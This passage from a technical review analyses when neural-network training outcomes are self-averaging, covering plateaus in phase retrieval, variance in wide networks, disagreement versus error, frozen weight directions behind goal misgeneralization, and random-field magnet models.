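The starting point may itself be random. One example is a network with two hidden neurons that has to separate two clusters of points. It has only two output weights, one per hidden neuron, so their starting values don't average out as N grows. When the clusters are tight, the network learns the task if the two weights start with opposite signs, but gets stuck at a solution that misclassifies half the data if they start with the same sign. Each outcome has probability 1/2, and 500 simulated runs with 500 inputs matched this.

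A harder task has four clusters, two for each class. Each hidden neuron starts in one of four groups, one per cluster, with equal probability, and training succeeds if every group has at least one neuron. With four hidden neurons, the fewest that Ben Arous and colleagues consider for this task, 9.4% of runs succeed. Their formula gives 62% for 8 neurons, 96% for 16 and 99.96% for 32. Extra width makes the outcome predictable here because a wider network is more likely to start with a neuron in every group.

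### Plateaus and the sign of a tiny overlap

Even when the starting overlap shrinks to zero as N grows, training can magnify it. The simplest case is phase retrieval, in which the teacher outputs the square of its weighted sum. The labels are the same for teacher weights T and −T, so no learner can recover the teacher's sign.

Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, reduce this problem to one equation for the overlap m between student and teacher. With noiseless labels and small updates, and with time in suitable units, it is

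dm/dt = 4m(1 − m²).

The error is 2(1 − m²), which is zero at both m = 1 and m = −1. At m = 0 the error is at its highest and the speed is zero, so a student that started exactly there would never learn. A random start gives m = z/√N, where z is a standard Gaussian number. The overlap then grows exponentially while the error barely moves, which produces a plateau in the learning curve. The solution of the equation is

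m²/(1 − m²) = (z²/N) · e^(8t),

so the error has fallen by half at time (ln N − ln z²)/8. Larger networks start closer to m = 0 and take longer to leave. The variation between runs comes from ln z², whose distribution doesn't depend on N at all.

| Inputs N | Mean escape time | Standard deviation | Relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.28 | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.89 | 0.28 | 15% |
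| 1,000,000,000 | 2.75 | 0.28 | 10% |

The escape time is self-averaging, but only just. Its relative variance falls as 1/(ln N)², which is slower than any power of N.

The error during the escape is not self-averaging. When the median run has lost half its error, a tenth of runs still have about 97% of theirs or more, and another tenth have 14% or less. These figures are the same for a thousand inputs as for a billion. By the end of training all runs have the same error again, although half have reached T and half −T.

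How long a plateau lasts depends on the shape of the average loss near zero overlap. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, classify tasks by an information exponent k, the power of the overlap m in the first non-constant term of the loss. The number of examples needed is of order N for k = 1, N log N for k = 2 (which includes phase retrieval) and N^(k−1) for larger k, up to logarithmic factors. For k ≥ 2, training uses nearly all the examples to escape the plateau. In their simulations with 3,000 inputs, runs from random starts spread out visibly during training, while those that started with an overlap of 0.5 stayed close together.

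At k = 3, the overlap m initially grows at a rate proportional to m² instead of m. A run that starts with half the overlap of another then takes about twice as long to escape, whereas in phase retrieval it would escape only a fixed amount of time later. The relative spread of escape times therefore does not shrink with N, so the escape time is not self-averaging.

With larger updates, the sequence of examples also affects which branch a run takes. The 2022 paper treats a problem in which the learner sees matrices λvvᵀ plus noise and has to find the direction v, again only up to sign. Early in training, the overlap multiplied by √N follows

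dm̃ = 4(λ − 1)m̃ dt + 2√2 dB,

which amplifies any deviation from zero if the signal strength λ is above 1. At λ = 1.2, one of the values in the simulations, this equation implies that the examples contribute five times as much as the initialization to the variance of the amplified overlap. About 37% of runs would then end with the opposite sign to the one they started with. Fixing the initialization and changing only the data order would still leave the branch uncertain.

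Networks with several hidden neurons have plateaus too. Goldt and colleagues describe how every student neuron at first overlaps about equally with every teacher neuron and specializes only later. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* explains the plateau as a fixed point of the order parameters with one weakly repelling direction. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) followed a student with two hidden neurons from 100 random starts and found slightly longer plateaus with 10 million inputs than with 100,000. One would expect this if larger networks start closer to the symmetric point.

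Arnaboldi and colleagues find that adding hidden neurons speeds up phase retrieval by at most a constant factor. According to *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026), this is because the student's neurons hardly interact until their overlaps have grown.

In phase retrieval, students at T and −T produce the same output for every input, so the choice of branch does not affect the error. The same is true when two student neurons swap roles. Because of this symmetry, the final error agrees between runs even though the choice itself never averages out.

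### Predictions of wide networks

So far the number of inputs has gone to infinity while the hidden layer stayed small. Another line of theory fixes the inputs and the training set and makes the hidden layers very wide, so from here on N is the number of neurons per layer. If the network divides the sum over its last hidden layer by √N, as in the older theory, the hidden neurons of a very wide network barely change in training. Dividing by N instead, with a suitably larger learning rate, lets them keep learning features at any width. Researchers call this the mean-field or maximal-update scaling.

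Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated how much finite-width networks differ between initializations. The order parameters are the networks' predictions and their kernels, which are tables of how similarly a layer responds to each pair of inputs. Each kernel entry is an average over N neurons, so a random initialization shifts it by about 1/√N. These shifts pass from layer to layer and change the prediction errors, which affect the rest of training. To leading order, the variance of every prediction is still proportional to 1/N.

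The variances predicted by the theory closely matched those measured across 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, trained on a single example. The variance of the prediction on that example first rose, then vanished as the networks fitted it. On a new input some variance remained, but less when the networks learned features more strongly. Among six-layer image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with eight initializations per width, the wider networks varied more at the same point in training because they learned faster. At equal accuracy, they consistently varied less.

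These results apply to individual predictions, whereas the perceptron theory described only the overall error. Two Hebb students with the same error could misclassify different inputs. Here every network has the same training set and the width goes to infinity, so the output for each input converges along with the error.

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) looked for this convergence in larger networks, mostly with fresh data at each step. They trained networks of increasing width and checked whether their losses, internal representations and predictions on individual test inputs approached those of the widest one.

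| Task | Training | Width at which results were nearly consistent |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | Four passes, with random alterations | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | One pass | About 4,000 |

All three widths are within the range that developers use; the language model GPT-3 had a width of 12,288. The variance between initializations also fell in inverse proportion to width. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes this variance, but an average of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. Narrow networks therefore have a systematic difference from wide ones, or bias, which Vyas and colleagues found was much larger than the variance.

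*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) derives an explicit form for the final function of networks trained to convergence. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum over the training examples, where each example counts according to its similarity to the new input, and the measure of similarity adapts to the data. One version of the result covers training with added noise, and another covers noiseless training with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero. In both, the training set and training settings fully determine the function. Networks of width 5,000 trained on 300 images agreed well with the theory. Without weight decay, the final function did not have this form.

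### Long training and large datasets

The results for wide networks take the width N to infinity while the training set stays fixed. In a simple model with P training examples, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the variance adds an amount of order P/N to the total training error, and that their approximation breaks down when P is comparable to N. This limit would rule out most practical networks, but it is evidently too pessimistic for some real tasks. The data in their model had no structure, and the networks of width 128 that Vyas and colleagues trained on 5 million images were nearly consistent even though P was far larger than N. Nobody has a formula that replaces P/N for such tasks.

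Training time also limits self-averaging. On ImageNet and on text, networks of different widths agreed early in training and then diverged, the narrowest first, so the width needed for agreement grows as training continues. The older theory has a similar limit. The bound of Reents and Urbanczik becomes uninformative after a time proportional to ln N, which is about how long a phase retrieval student needs just to leave its plateau.

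Reusing training examples correlates the weights with the training inputs. The central limit theorem then no longer applies to the student's weighted sums on those inputs, as Coolen and Saad (1999) explain in *Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets I*. Large perceptrons can still follow a deterministic path, but describing it takes the whole distribution of these sums in addition to r and q. When Vyas and colleagues trained image networks for many passes over 200,000 pictures, the very small training errors did not converge even at the largest widths, although the differences in test performance did go to zero.

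Developers usually increase width, data and training time together. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) points out that in the usual wide-network theory the number of order parameters grows with the number of examples and training steps. A law of large numbers for a fixed number of quantities does not automatically hold when that number grows.

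## Why a stable error rate does not fix single answers or untested behavior

A large perceptron makes errors at nearly the same rate whichever training set it learned from. Its answer to a particular question and its behavior on inputs unlike its training data can still depend on the training set.

### Equal error rates, different mistakes

Take two Hebb students that learn from the same teacher but from separate training sets, with five examples per weight. Each has an overlap R of about 0.872 with the teacher. The rest of each student's weight vector points in a random direction at right angles to the teacher, and in a high-dimensional space two such directions are almost perpendicular to each other. The students therefore have only the teacher's direction in common, and their overlap is R², about 0.761. The wedge argument applies to two students just as it does to a student and a teacher,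 so they disagree on

arccos(0.761)/π ≈ 22.5%

of new inputs, although each is wrong on only 16.3%. Both are wrong on about 5% of inputs, so the second student answers correctly on more than two thirds of the first one's mistakes.

The disagreement rate is also self-averaging. For Gaussian inputs, its standard deviation is about 0.15/√N, or 0.15 percentage points for 10,000 inputs. The theory can therefore predict how often two students will disagree, but not which of them will be wrong about a given input.

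Let h be the new input's component along the teacher's direction, scaled to have standard deviation 1. In the same units, the student's weighted sum is Rh + √(1 − R²)z, where z is a standard Gaussian number that depends on the training set. The student is wrong if this sum and h have opposite signs, which happens with probability Φ(−1.78|h|) at α = 5, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 43% for h = 0.1, 19% for h = 0.5 and 3.7% for h = 1. These probabilities don't depend on N, so a larger perceptron's answer to such an input is just as uncertain.

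The error rate is stable because random inputs are nearly perpendicular, which makes the values of z for different inputs nearly independent. Something similar seems to happen in real networks. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2024) trained 60,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Jordan estimated that the true error rate, on unlimited new images, had a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points between runs. When training stopped after 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the standard deviation was 0.52 points, and the errors were no longer independent.

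### When disagreement equals error

Gibbs students trained on the same training set disagree less than Hebb students do. If the teacher comes from the distribution that the students assume, the Nishimori identity makes the teacher interchangeable with another student, so two students disagree exactly as often, on average, as a student and the teacher do.

| Examples per weight α | Hebb: error | Hebb: disagreement, separate training sets | Gibbs: error | Gibbs: disagreement, same training set |
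|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 37.3% | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 8.7% | 12.2% | 3.1% | 3.1% |

If a share ψ of the Gibbs students of one training set answers +1 on an input, two random students disagree with probability 2ψ(1 − ψ). Given the training set, the teacher also answers +1 with probability ψ, so a student is wrong with the same probability, 2ψ(1 − ψ). *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* writes the generalization error as the average of this quantity. But when Hebb students have separate training sets, the majority always agrees with the teacher. If a share p of them is wrong about an input, p is below one half, so two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is larger than p. Gibbs students of one training set are affected by the same accidents of that set, so on some inputs most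 of them are wrong.

The identity is exact at any N, but only on average over teachers and training sets. According to the quantum-perceptron paper, it doesn't show that overlaps concentrate, which takes a separate proof. The identity also holds layer by layer in deep networks, where *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine* (2023) suggests using it to check whether a simulation has reached equilibrium. Aubin derives a related result. For squared error, it means that a Gibbs student's error is twice that of the average prediction of all the students, so half of its error comes from drawing one student at random instead of averaging over all of them.

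All this depends on the students' assumptions being right. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* finds that a teacher that gives noisy answers resembles a typical student only if the students assume the correct noise level. With many examples, a single student does best when it assumes about 0.61 times that level, but the students then cluster more tightly than they should and agree with one another more than with the teacher.

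The equality also holds approximately for practical networks. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures each and compared them in pairs. In principle, two networks with the same error rate could have a disagreement rate anywhere from zero to twice that error rate.

| What differed between the two networks | Error | Disagreement |
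|---|---|---|
| Training images (no overlap) | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initialization only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The networks in the first row disagree less often than the perceptron model predicts. Hebb students with an error of 34.1% and separate training sets would disagree on about 43% of inputs, so these networks evidently share many mistakes even when they share no training images.

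Jiang and colleagues explain the equality by calibration. An ensemble of runs is calibrated if, among the inputs on which a share q of the runs gives a certain answer, that answer is correct for a share q of the inputs. With two classes, error and disagreement on those inputs are then both 2q(1 − q), by the same argument as for Gibbs students, so the equality holds on average over runs. They were surprised that a single pair of networks usually came close to it, but this is expected if both rates are self-averaging.

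In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out that using disagreement to estimate error without correct answers is circular, because the estimate depends on the ensemble being calibrated, and checking calibration on new data requires correct answers for those data. In an ensemble of 25 networks, they found that calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse again on images from a different source. The gap between error and disagreement nevertheless stayed fairly flat as disagreement rose, which the calibration measures do not explain. Jiang and colleagues had also tested networks on a different style of picture from the one they trained on. When the networks were pretrained, disagreement approximately equaled error for most pairs of styles, but not for three, including training on photographs and testing on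 sketches.

Jordan proved that calibration also makes some variation in the measured error rate unavoidable. If a share q of runs agree on an answer, its variance between runs is q(1 − q), which under calibration is half the chance of error. If errors on different inputs are independent, the error rate on n test inputs has a variance of error/(2n). With 10% error and 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.22 points, even if every network has the same true error rate.

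### A direction that training never tests

The inputs discussed so far resembled the training data. On inputs that don't, training runs can behave differently even if their measured error is the same. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Going to the corner is a proxy for the intended goal of going to the cheese, and almost nothing in training distinguishes the two.

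A linear perceptron, which outputs the weighted sum J·ξ, is enough to model this. Suppose the training inputs contain two patterns, an intended cue and a proxy, that are always equally strong. Let u be the unit vector pointing from the proxy pattern to the cue pattern. Every training input then has zero component along u. The input √N u is as long as a typical training input, but it combines the cue with the reversed proxy. A student follows the cue if its output on this input is positive, and the proxy if it is negative.

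Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights according to

dJ/dt = (1/P) Σ (y_μ − J·ξ_μ) ξ_μ.

The right-hand side is a sum of multiples of training inputs, none of which has a component along u, so training never changes J·u. If the initial weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance σ²/N, the output on √N u is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² for every N. Half of all runs follow the cue and half follow the proxy, and both groups have the same error on inputs like the training data.

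Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions in which no learning occurs the frozen subspace. Such directions exist even without a proxy if there are fewer examples than weights. A linear student with 1,000 weights and 500 examples has 500 frozen directions. The ordinary generalization error is still stable because it sums the contributions of all 500, and this total typically varies by at most about 6% between initializations. However, the randomness left over from initialization completely determines the output on √N u.

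In deep nonlinear networks, the learned and untouched parts of the weights are less clearly separated. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) assumes that the final weights consist of a learned part and an untouched initial part, and cites measurements suggesting that learning happens mainly in a few directions. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that networks with equal training performance can compute their outputs in different ways and so generalize differently. They conclude that standard tests are not enough to show that a widely used system is safe.

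The linear model also implies that a run's starting point matters. If several runs fine-tune the same pretrained network on data that never vary along u, they all keep that network's value of J·u and therefore agree on √N u. A developer might then take the disposition to be stable, although a second pretraining run could reverse it.

### What removes the randomness

Under weight decay at a rate κ, J·u falls as e^(−κt) because the data do not constrain it, and the output on √N u goes to zero. In simulations of deep linear networks, *Minnorm training* (2018) used a method that also shrinks the weights in frozen directions. This method reached the same test error whatever the size of the initial weights, while the test error of ordinary gradient descent depended on that size.

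However, a smaller number still has a sign, and the sign may be all that matters for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a test input also has other features that add the same amount m to the output in every run. If m = σ/2, the output is positive in 69% of runs without weight decay. Once decay has reduced the random part by a factor of e², about 7.4, the output is positive in 99.99% of runs. If m were negative, nearly every run would follow the proxy, so weight decay can make the runs agree on a wrong answer.

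Training examples that vary along u teach the correct value of J·u, but slowly if they are rare. Suppose one example in 100 breaks the link between cue and proxy, and these examples vary along u as much as ordinary examples vary along any other direction. When examples are plentiful, the gap between J·u and the teacher's value shrinks roughly as e^(−λt) with λ = 0.01, compared with e^(−t) in ordinary directions. The gap falls to 5% of its initial size by t = 3 in an ordinary direction and by t = 300 along u. A run that stops at t = 30 still has about 74% of its original random preference along u.

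Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related result for agents that learn from rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within some tolerance of the best possible. If the share of training situations that distinguish the proxy from the goal is no larger than the tolerance, one of the acceptable policies pursues the proxy perfectly and does badly in deployment. They prove only that such a policy exists, not how likely training is to find it. Their remedy is to keep training on the situations where the current policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. This brings the distinguishing cases into training if developers can produce them and reward them correctly.

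Noisy labels bring back some of the randomness. Advani and Saxe show that a student overfits noise most in the directions where the data vary least. In the linear model, let s² be the variance of the noise and f the share of examples that vary along u. With more examples than weights and very long training, the output on √N u has variance s²/(f(α − 1)) across training sets. For s = 0.1, f = 0.01 and α = 5, its standard deviation is 0.5, compared with 0.05 in an ordinary direction, and neither shrinks as N grows.

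### When many frozen directions average out

The third way to remove the randomness is for a behavior to depend on many frozen directions at once. For example, the overall strength of a network's reaction to unfamiliar patterns might depend on the mean square of the outputs along K such directions. Each squared output has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so the mean of K independent ones has variance 2σ⁴/K and relative variance 2/K.

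| Frozen directions K | Relative variance | Typical deviation from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 141% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 20,000 | 0.0001 | 1% |

The behavior is self-averaging if K grows with the network, even though the data constrain none of its components, but if K stays fixed, making the network larger doesn't reduce the variation. Correlations also limit the averaging. If the outputs along any two directions had a correlation of 0.3, the relative variance would level off at 0.18 as K grew, which is a typical deviation of 42%.

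A threshold can undo the averaging. If the behavior depends on whether the sum of the K outputs is positive, it remains a coin toss for any K, because the sum is as likely to be negative as positive. But if each direction independently favors the cue in 55% of runs and the majority decides, the behavior follows the cue in about 84% of runs with 101 directions and in 99.9% with 1,001.

A disposition is therefore self-averaging if it is a smooth average over many weakly dependent components that the data constrain. Unconstrained components can also average out if there are enough of them. But a disposition may not be self-averaging if it depends on one unconstrained direction or is measured with a single prompt.

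Adding prompts helps only if they test different things. If 1,000 prompts present the same choice between the cue and the proxy in different words, and the sign of J·u determines each answer, the behavior rate is 0% in half of all runs and 100% in the other half, just as it would be with one prompt. The errors of Jordan's networks were nearly independent across images, except for a few visually similar pairs, but a test for one narrow disposition may consist almost entirely of similar prompts.

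### Solvable theories of error under distribution shift

The linear model was tested on a single input. Theories of distribution shift usually concern the average error over a new distribution of inputs. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used the replica method to calculate this average for kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts outputs from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the kernel. It also describes very wide networks whose hidden neurons barely change in training.

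Canatar and colleagues' formula depends on a matrix that compares how strongly the kernel's features vary, alone and together, in the training and test distributions. Using 1,000 images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9, they found that a shift between the two distributions could raise or lower the error, depending on the test distribution. Networks with 2,000 neurons per layer matched the predictions.

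The linear case shows what happens to directions that are missing from the training data. Suppose the inputs vary along M directions in training, and equally along all directions in testing. Without noise, and with a negligible penalty on large weights, the formula for P examples reduces to

error = (1 − P/M) × (teacher's squared weights in the M directions) + (teacher's squared weights in all other directions),

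where the first term is zero once P exceeds M. More data cannot reduce the second term. In one of their examples, the teacher uses 60 directions, but 40 of them carry nearly all its weight. Training inputs that vary only along those 40 leave an expected error of about 0.5% of the teacher's total squared weight, and inputs that vary along only 30 of them leave about 25%. Narrow training data can still be the better choice when examples are scarce. With 40 examples, inputs that vary along all 60 directions give an error of 33%.

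This permanent error is the same in every run because kernel regression has no random starting weights and gives the missing directions a weight of exactly zero. Gradient descent from random weights would leave the starting values in those directions unchanged, as in the linear model above.

The theory averages over both test inputs and training sets. Canatar and colleagues note that the error varies randomly with the training set, and they expect it to concentrate around its mean as the training set grows. Their simulations, with 30 to 35 repetitions, support this for broad test distributions. The same concentration doesn't follow when the test distribution narrows to a single input. The formula can still give the mean squared error over training sets, but there is no averaging over inputs to keep an individual network's error close to that mean. The calculation also splits the mean error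 into a bias that all training sets share and a variance between them. The squared difference between the outputs of two networks trained on separate sets is, on average, twice that variance.

Disagreement can therefore reveal only part of the error under a shift. It can still be a useful guide when error on the new data is a linear function of error on the old data and disagreement follows the same line, as happens in many experiments. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, analyze when this occurs in random-features regression, where the first layer is random and only the output weights are trained. Their experiments on image datasets agree with the theory.

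In the linear model, disagreement between runs is informative in some cases but not others. If each run is equally likely to follow the cue or the proxy, half the runs are wrong and two random runs disagree half the time, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate. But if weight decay has removed the random part and the remaining features favor the proxy, all runs are wrong and none disagree.

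## When the choice between two solutions stays random at any size

In the linear model, training never changes the direction that separates the cue from the proxy, so which one a run follows depends only on chance. More often, the data or the architecture slightly favors one solution. Whether this slight preference makes all runs agree depends on how the preference grows with network size.

### How a slight preference grows

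The networks that fit the training data can be sorted into two classes, A and B, such as those that follow the cue and those that follow the proxy. Under the Gibbs distribution, the odds of A against B are Z_A/Z_B, where Z_A and Z_B are the two classes' contributions to the partition function. At zero temperature, Z_A is the volume of weight vectors in A that fit every example. The probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−Λ)), where Λ = ln(Z_A/Z_B) is the log-odds.

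Suppose class A leaves each weight about 1% more room than class B. With N weights, the ratio of the volumes is 1.01^N, so the log-odds Λ are close to 0.01N. The odds are then 2.7 to 1 at N = 100, 22,000 to 1 at N = 1,000 and about 10^43 to 1 at N = 10,000. If the log-odds grow in proportion to N, nearly every run at large N therefore ends in the same class, even when the advantage per weight is tiny.

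The training set contributes to the log-odds too. Each example shifts Λ up or down, and the sum of these shifts varies from one training set to another. If there are N nearly independent shifts with a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of √N. Adding this to a mean of 0.01N gives a different picture:

| Weights N | Mean of Λ | Standard deviation of Λ | Training sets that favor B |
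|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 316 | 0.08% |

At N = 1,000, 38% of training sets favor B, most of them by very large odds, even though the mean alone would make A almost certain. The mean becomes larger than the random part only when N exceeds 10,000.

If the mean is exactly zero, only the random part of order √N remains. Each training set then firmly determines the choice, with half of them leading to A and half to B. Two runs therefore agree if they share a training set, but disagree half the time if they use separate ones.

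If Λ stays of order 1 as N grows, runs on the same training set can end in different classes of solution. Suppose the inverse temperature β is 1 and only four training examples distinguish the classes. Class A gets three of them right and class B gets the other one right. If the classes are otherwise equal, B makes two more errors, so Λ = 2 and 88% of runs end in A. This percentage is the same whether the rest of the training set contains a thousand examples or a billion.

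### Training sets that settle the choice

Kabluchko and Löwe (2023), in *Propagation of chaos in the Random field Curie-Weiss model*, proved that log-odds of order √N have this effect in a simple magnet. Each of its N spins σ_i is +1 or −1, every spin attracts every other equally, and a random field h_i pushes each spin up or down. The fields are frozen, like a training set. The energy of a configuration is

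−(1/2N) Σ σ_i σ_j − Σ h_i σ_i,

where the first sum runs over all pairs of i and j. At low temperature, the attraction makes most spins line up, and if the fields are symmetric on average, the mostly-up and mostly-down states tie.

For almost any draw of the fields, however, the Gibbs distribution of a large magnet lies almost entirely in one of the tied states, and the fields determine which one. In that state, any fixed number of spins behave almost independently. Without fields, the distribution is an equal mixture of the two states.

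The proof also shows why the fields have so much influence. Each state's weight contains the exponential of a sum of N independent random terms, one per site, and these sums differ between states by order √N. For example, if each field is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability and β = 1.5, the average spin is +0.82 in one state and −0.82 in the other, and Λ is about 0.50 times the surplus of up fields over down fields. Each additional surplus field multiplies the odds by only 1.65, but the typical surplus among 10,000 sites is about 100, which gives odds of about 5 × 10^21 to 1.

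| Sites N | Agreement between two draws with the same fields | Agreement with different fields |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 50% |

If a disposition behaved like this, a developer who retrained on one dataset with many seeds would see almost no variation in it, but retraining on a fresh sample of data would reverse it half the time.

### A magnet that stays undecided

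*Features of a spin glass in the random field Ising model* (Chatterjee, 2024) gives an exact case in which the log-odds stay of order 1. The Ising model is a grid of spins in which each spin interacts only with its nearest neighbors and tends to align with them. The grid has N sites in two or more dimensions, and the temperature is low enough for the spins to line up even without a field. Site i has a weak random field hJ_i/√N, where the J_i are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the constant h sets the field's strength. The field at any one site vanishes as the grid grows.

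Let m be the magnetization, meaning the average of all the spins in one configuration, and let ⟨m⟩ be its mean over the Gibbs distribution for one draw of the fields. Chatterjee proved that m² converges to a fixed number q, which depends only on the temperature and the dimension. Every large configuration is thus magnetized with strength √q, either up or down. The mean ⟨m⟩, however, converges in distribution to

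√q tanh(√q β h Z),

where β is the inverse temperature, Z is a standard Gaussian number that depends on the fields, and tanh x = (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)) rises from −1 to 1. The mean magnetization therefore remains random in an infinitely large system.

The formula follows from the energy difference between the two states. In the up state the average spin is √q, so the fields lower the energy by √q h (ΣJ_i)/√N. In the down state they raise it by the same amount. By the central limit theorem, (ΣJ_i)/√N is approximately a Gaussian random variable Z, so the log-odds of up against down are Λ = 2√q βhZ, which does not depend on N. The probability of up minus the probability of down is tanh(Λ/2), and multiplying this by √q gives ⟨m⟩.

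When √q βh = 1, the less likely direction still has a probability above 10% in about 73% of draws of the fields. Two configurations with the same fields point the same way about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for two with different fields. The draw of the fields accounts for 39% of the variance in direction, and the other 61% remains between configurations that share the same fields. None of these percentages changes with N.

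Chatterjee also shows that if h shrinks to zero as N grows, the fields stop mattering and every specimen approaches the same even split. If h grows without limit, however slowly, and the J_i are Gaussian, two configurations of one specimen almost always have the overlap typical of that specimen. A field of order 1/√N per site therefore separates fields too weak to influence the choice from fields strong enough to settle it.

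The corresponding case in learning is one where the evidence for choosing between the solutions doesn't accumulate. The number of distinguishing examples above stays at four as the training set grows. If they were instead a fixed share of the data, their combined effect would be at least of order √N and would settle the choice.

### What keeps two solutions tied

Two unrelated solutions tie only by coincidence. Suppose that, for a model with N weights, the log-odds between them have mean N(α − α*) and standard deviation √N, where α is the number of examples per weight and α* is the value at which they tie. The choice then varies appreciably between training sets only if α is within about 1/√N of α*, which is 0.01 for N = 10,000. Outside that range, nearly all large runs reach the same solution.

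Symmetry can produce a tie without any coincidence. Swapping two hidden neurons with all their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, so both arrangements fit any training set equally well. In the four-cluster task with four hidden neurons, Ben Arous and colleagues count 24 stable solutions, one for each of the 4! ways to assign one neuron to each cluster. Two successful runs use the same neuron for a given cluster only one time in four, but they classify inputs the same way. The response of a particular neuron is therefore not self-averaging, although the behavior of the whole network can be.

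The proofs of overlap concentration break such symmetries with the tiny hint about the teacher's weights. *Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference* compares this hint to the weak external field that physicists commonly use to select a magnet's up or down state. One version of the hint is a noisy observation of each weight with signal strength ε, where ε goes to zero but Nε goes to infinity. It acts on each weight like a field of order √ε, which is just above the 1/√N boundary in Chatterjee's theorem.

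In phase retrieval, for example, the hint distinguishes the teacher T from −T. Without it, a Gibbs student's overlap with the teacher is equally likely to be positive or negative, and only its square is predictable, like the magnetization in Chatterjee's model. The proofs therefore allow ties that a very weak hint can break, but they rule out a spread of overlaps that remains when the hint is given. Barbier's proof covers any amount of data and noise, but only for students with correct assumptions, which real networks do not have.

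### Critical points

In Wiseman and Domany's random-bond magnets, neither the magnetization nor the susceptibility (the strength of the response to a weak external field) is self-averaging at the critical temperature, where magnetic order sets in. The block argument fails at this temperature because parts of the magnet influence each other over distances as large as the magnet itself, leaving no independent blocks to average over.

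Wiseman and Domany (1998), in *Self-Averaging, Distribution of Pseudo-Critical Temperatures and Finite Size Scaling*, simulated three-dimensional magnets with randomly missing atoms. At the critical temperature, the relative variance approached a constant as the magnets grew. The constant was the same for any fraction of missing atoms, but it depended on whether every magnet had exactly the same number of missing atoms or only the same number on average. Amnon Aharony and Brooks Harris had predicted a constant, while Wiseman and Domany's own scaling theory had predicted a slow decline.

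This happens because each specimen has its own critical temperature, which can be found from the peak of its susceptibility. These temperatures scatter around their mean by an amount proportional to l^(−1/ν), where l is the specimen's side length and ν is one of the exponents that describe the transition. The range of temperatures over which a single specimen becomes ordered shrinks at the same rate. So at the mean critical temperature, some specimens are already well ordered and others are not, and the share of each stays the same at any size. When Wiseman and Domany instead measured each specimen at its own peak, the susceptibility fluctuated 70 times less.

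At some critical points, the relative variance still shrinks as the system grows. In a two-dimensional magnet model whose disorder becomes unimportant at large scales, it fell roughly as l^(−0.54), where l is the side length. Making each side ten times longer therefore reduces it about 3.5-fold, compared with 100-fold under strong self-averaging.

A sudden improvement during training can produce the same kind of variation. Suppose runs acquire an ability at times that differ by about 2% of the length of training, and the improvement also takes about 2%. At the average time, some runs would have the ability and others would not, though soon afterward all would have it. If larger networks shortened both intervals by the same factor, the variation at that moment would never disappear. The escape from the plateau in phase retrieval has this property, because neither the spread of escape times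 nor the duration of the escape depends on N. The exponents for magnets need not apply here, since they come from grids in which only neighbors interact.

### Spin glasses

Spin glasses combine frozen disorder with what *Spin Glasses* calls frustration, a conflict between interactions that no configuration can fully resolve. For example, if the interactions among three spins favor alignment between the first and second and between the second and third, but opposition between the first and third, every configuration leaves at least one interaction unsatisfied. In a large system, the unsatisfied interactions can be distributed in many ways.

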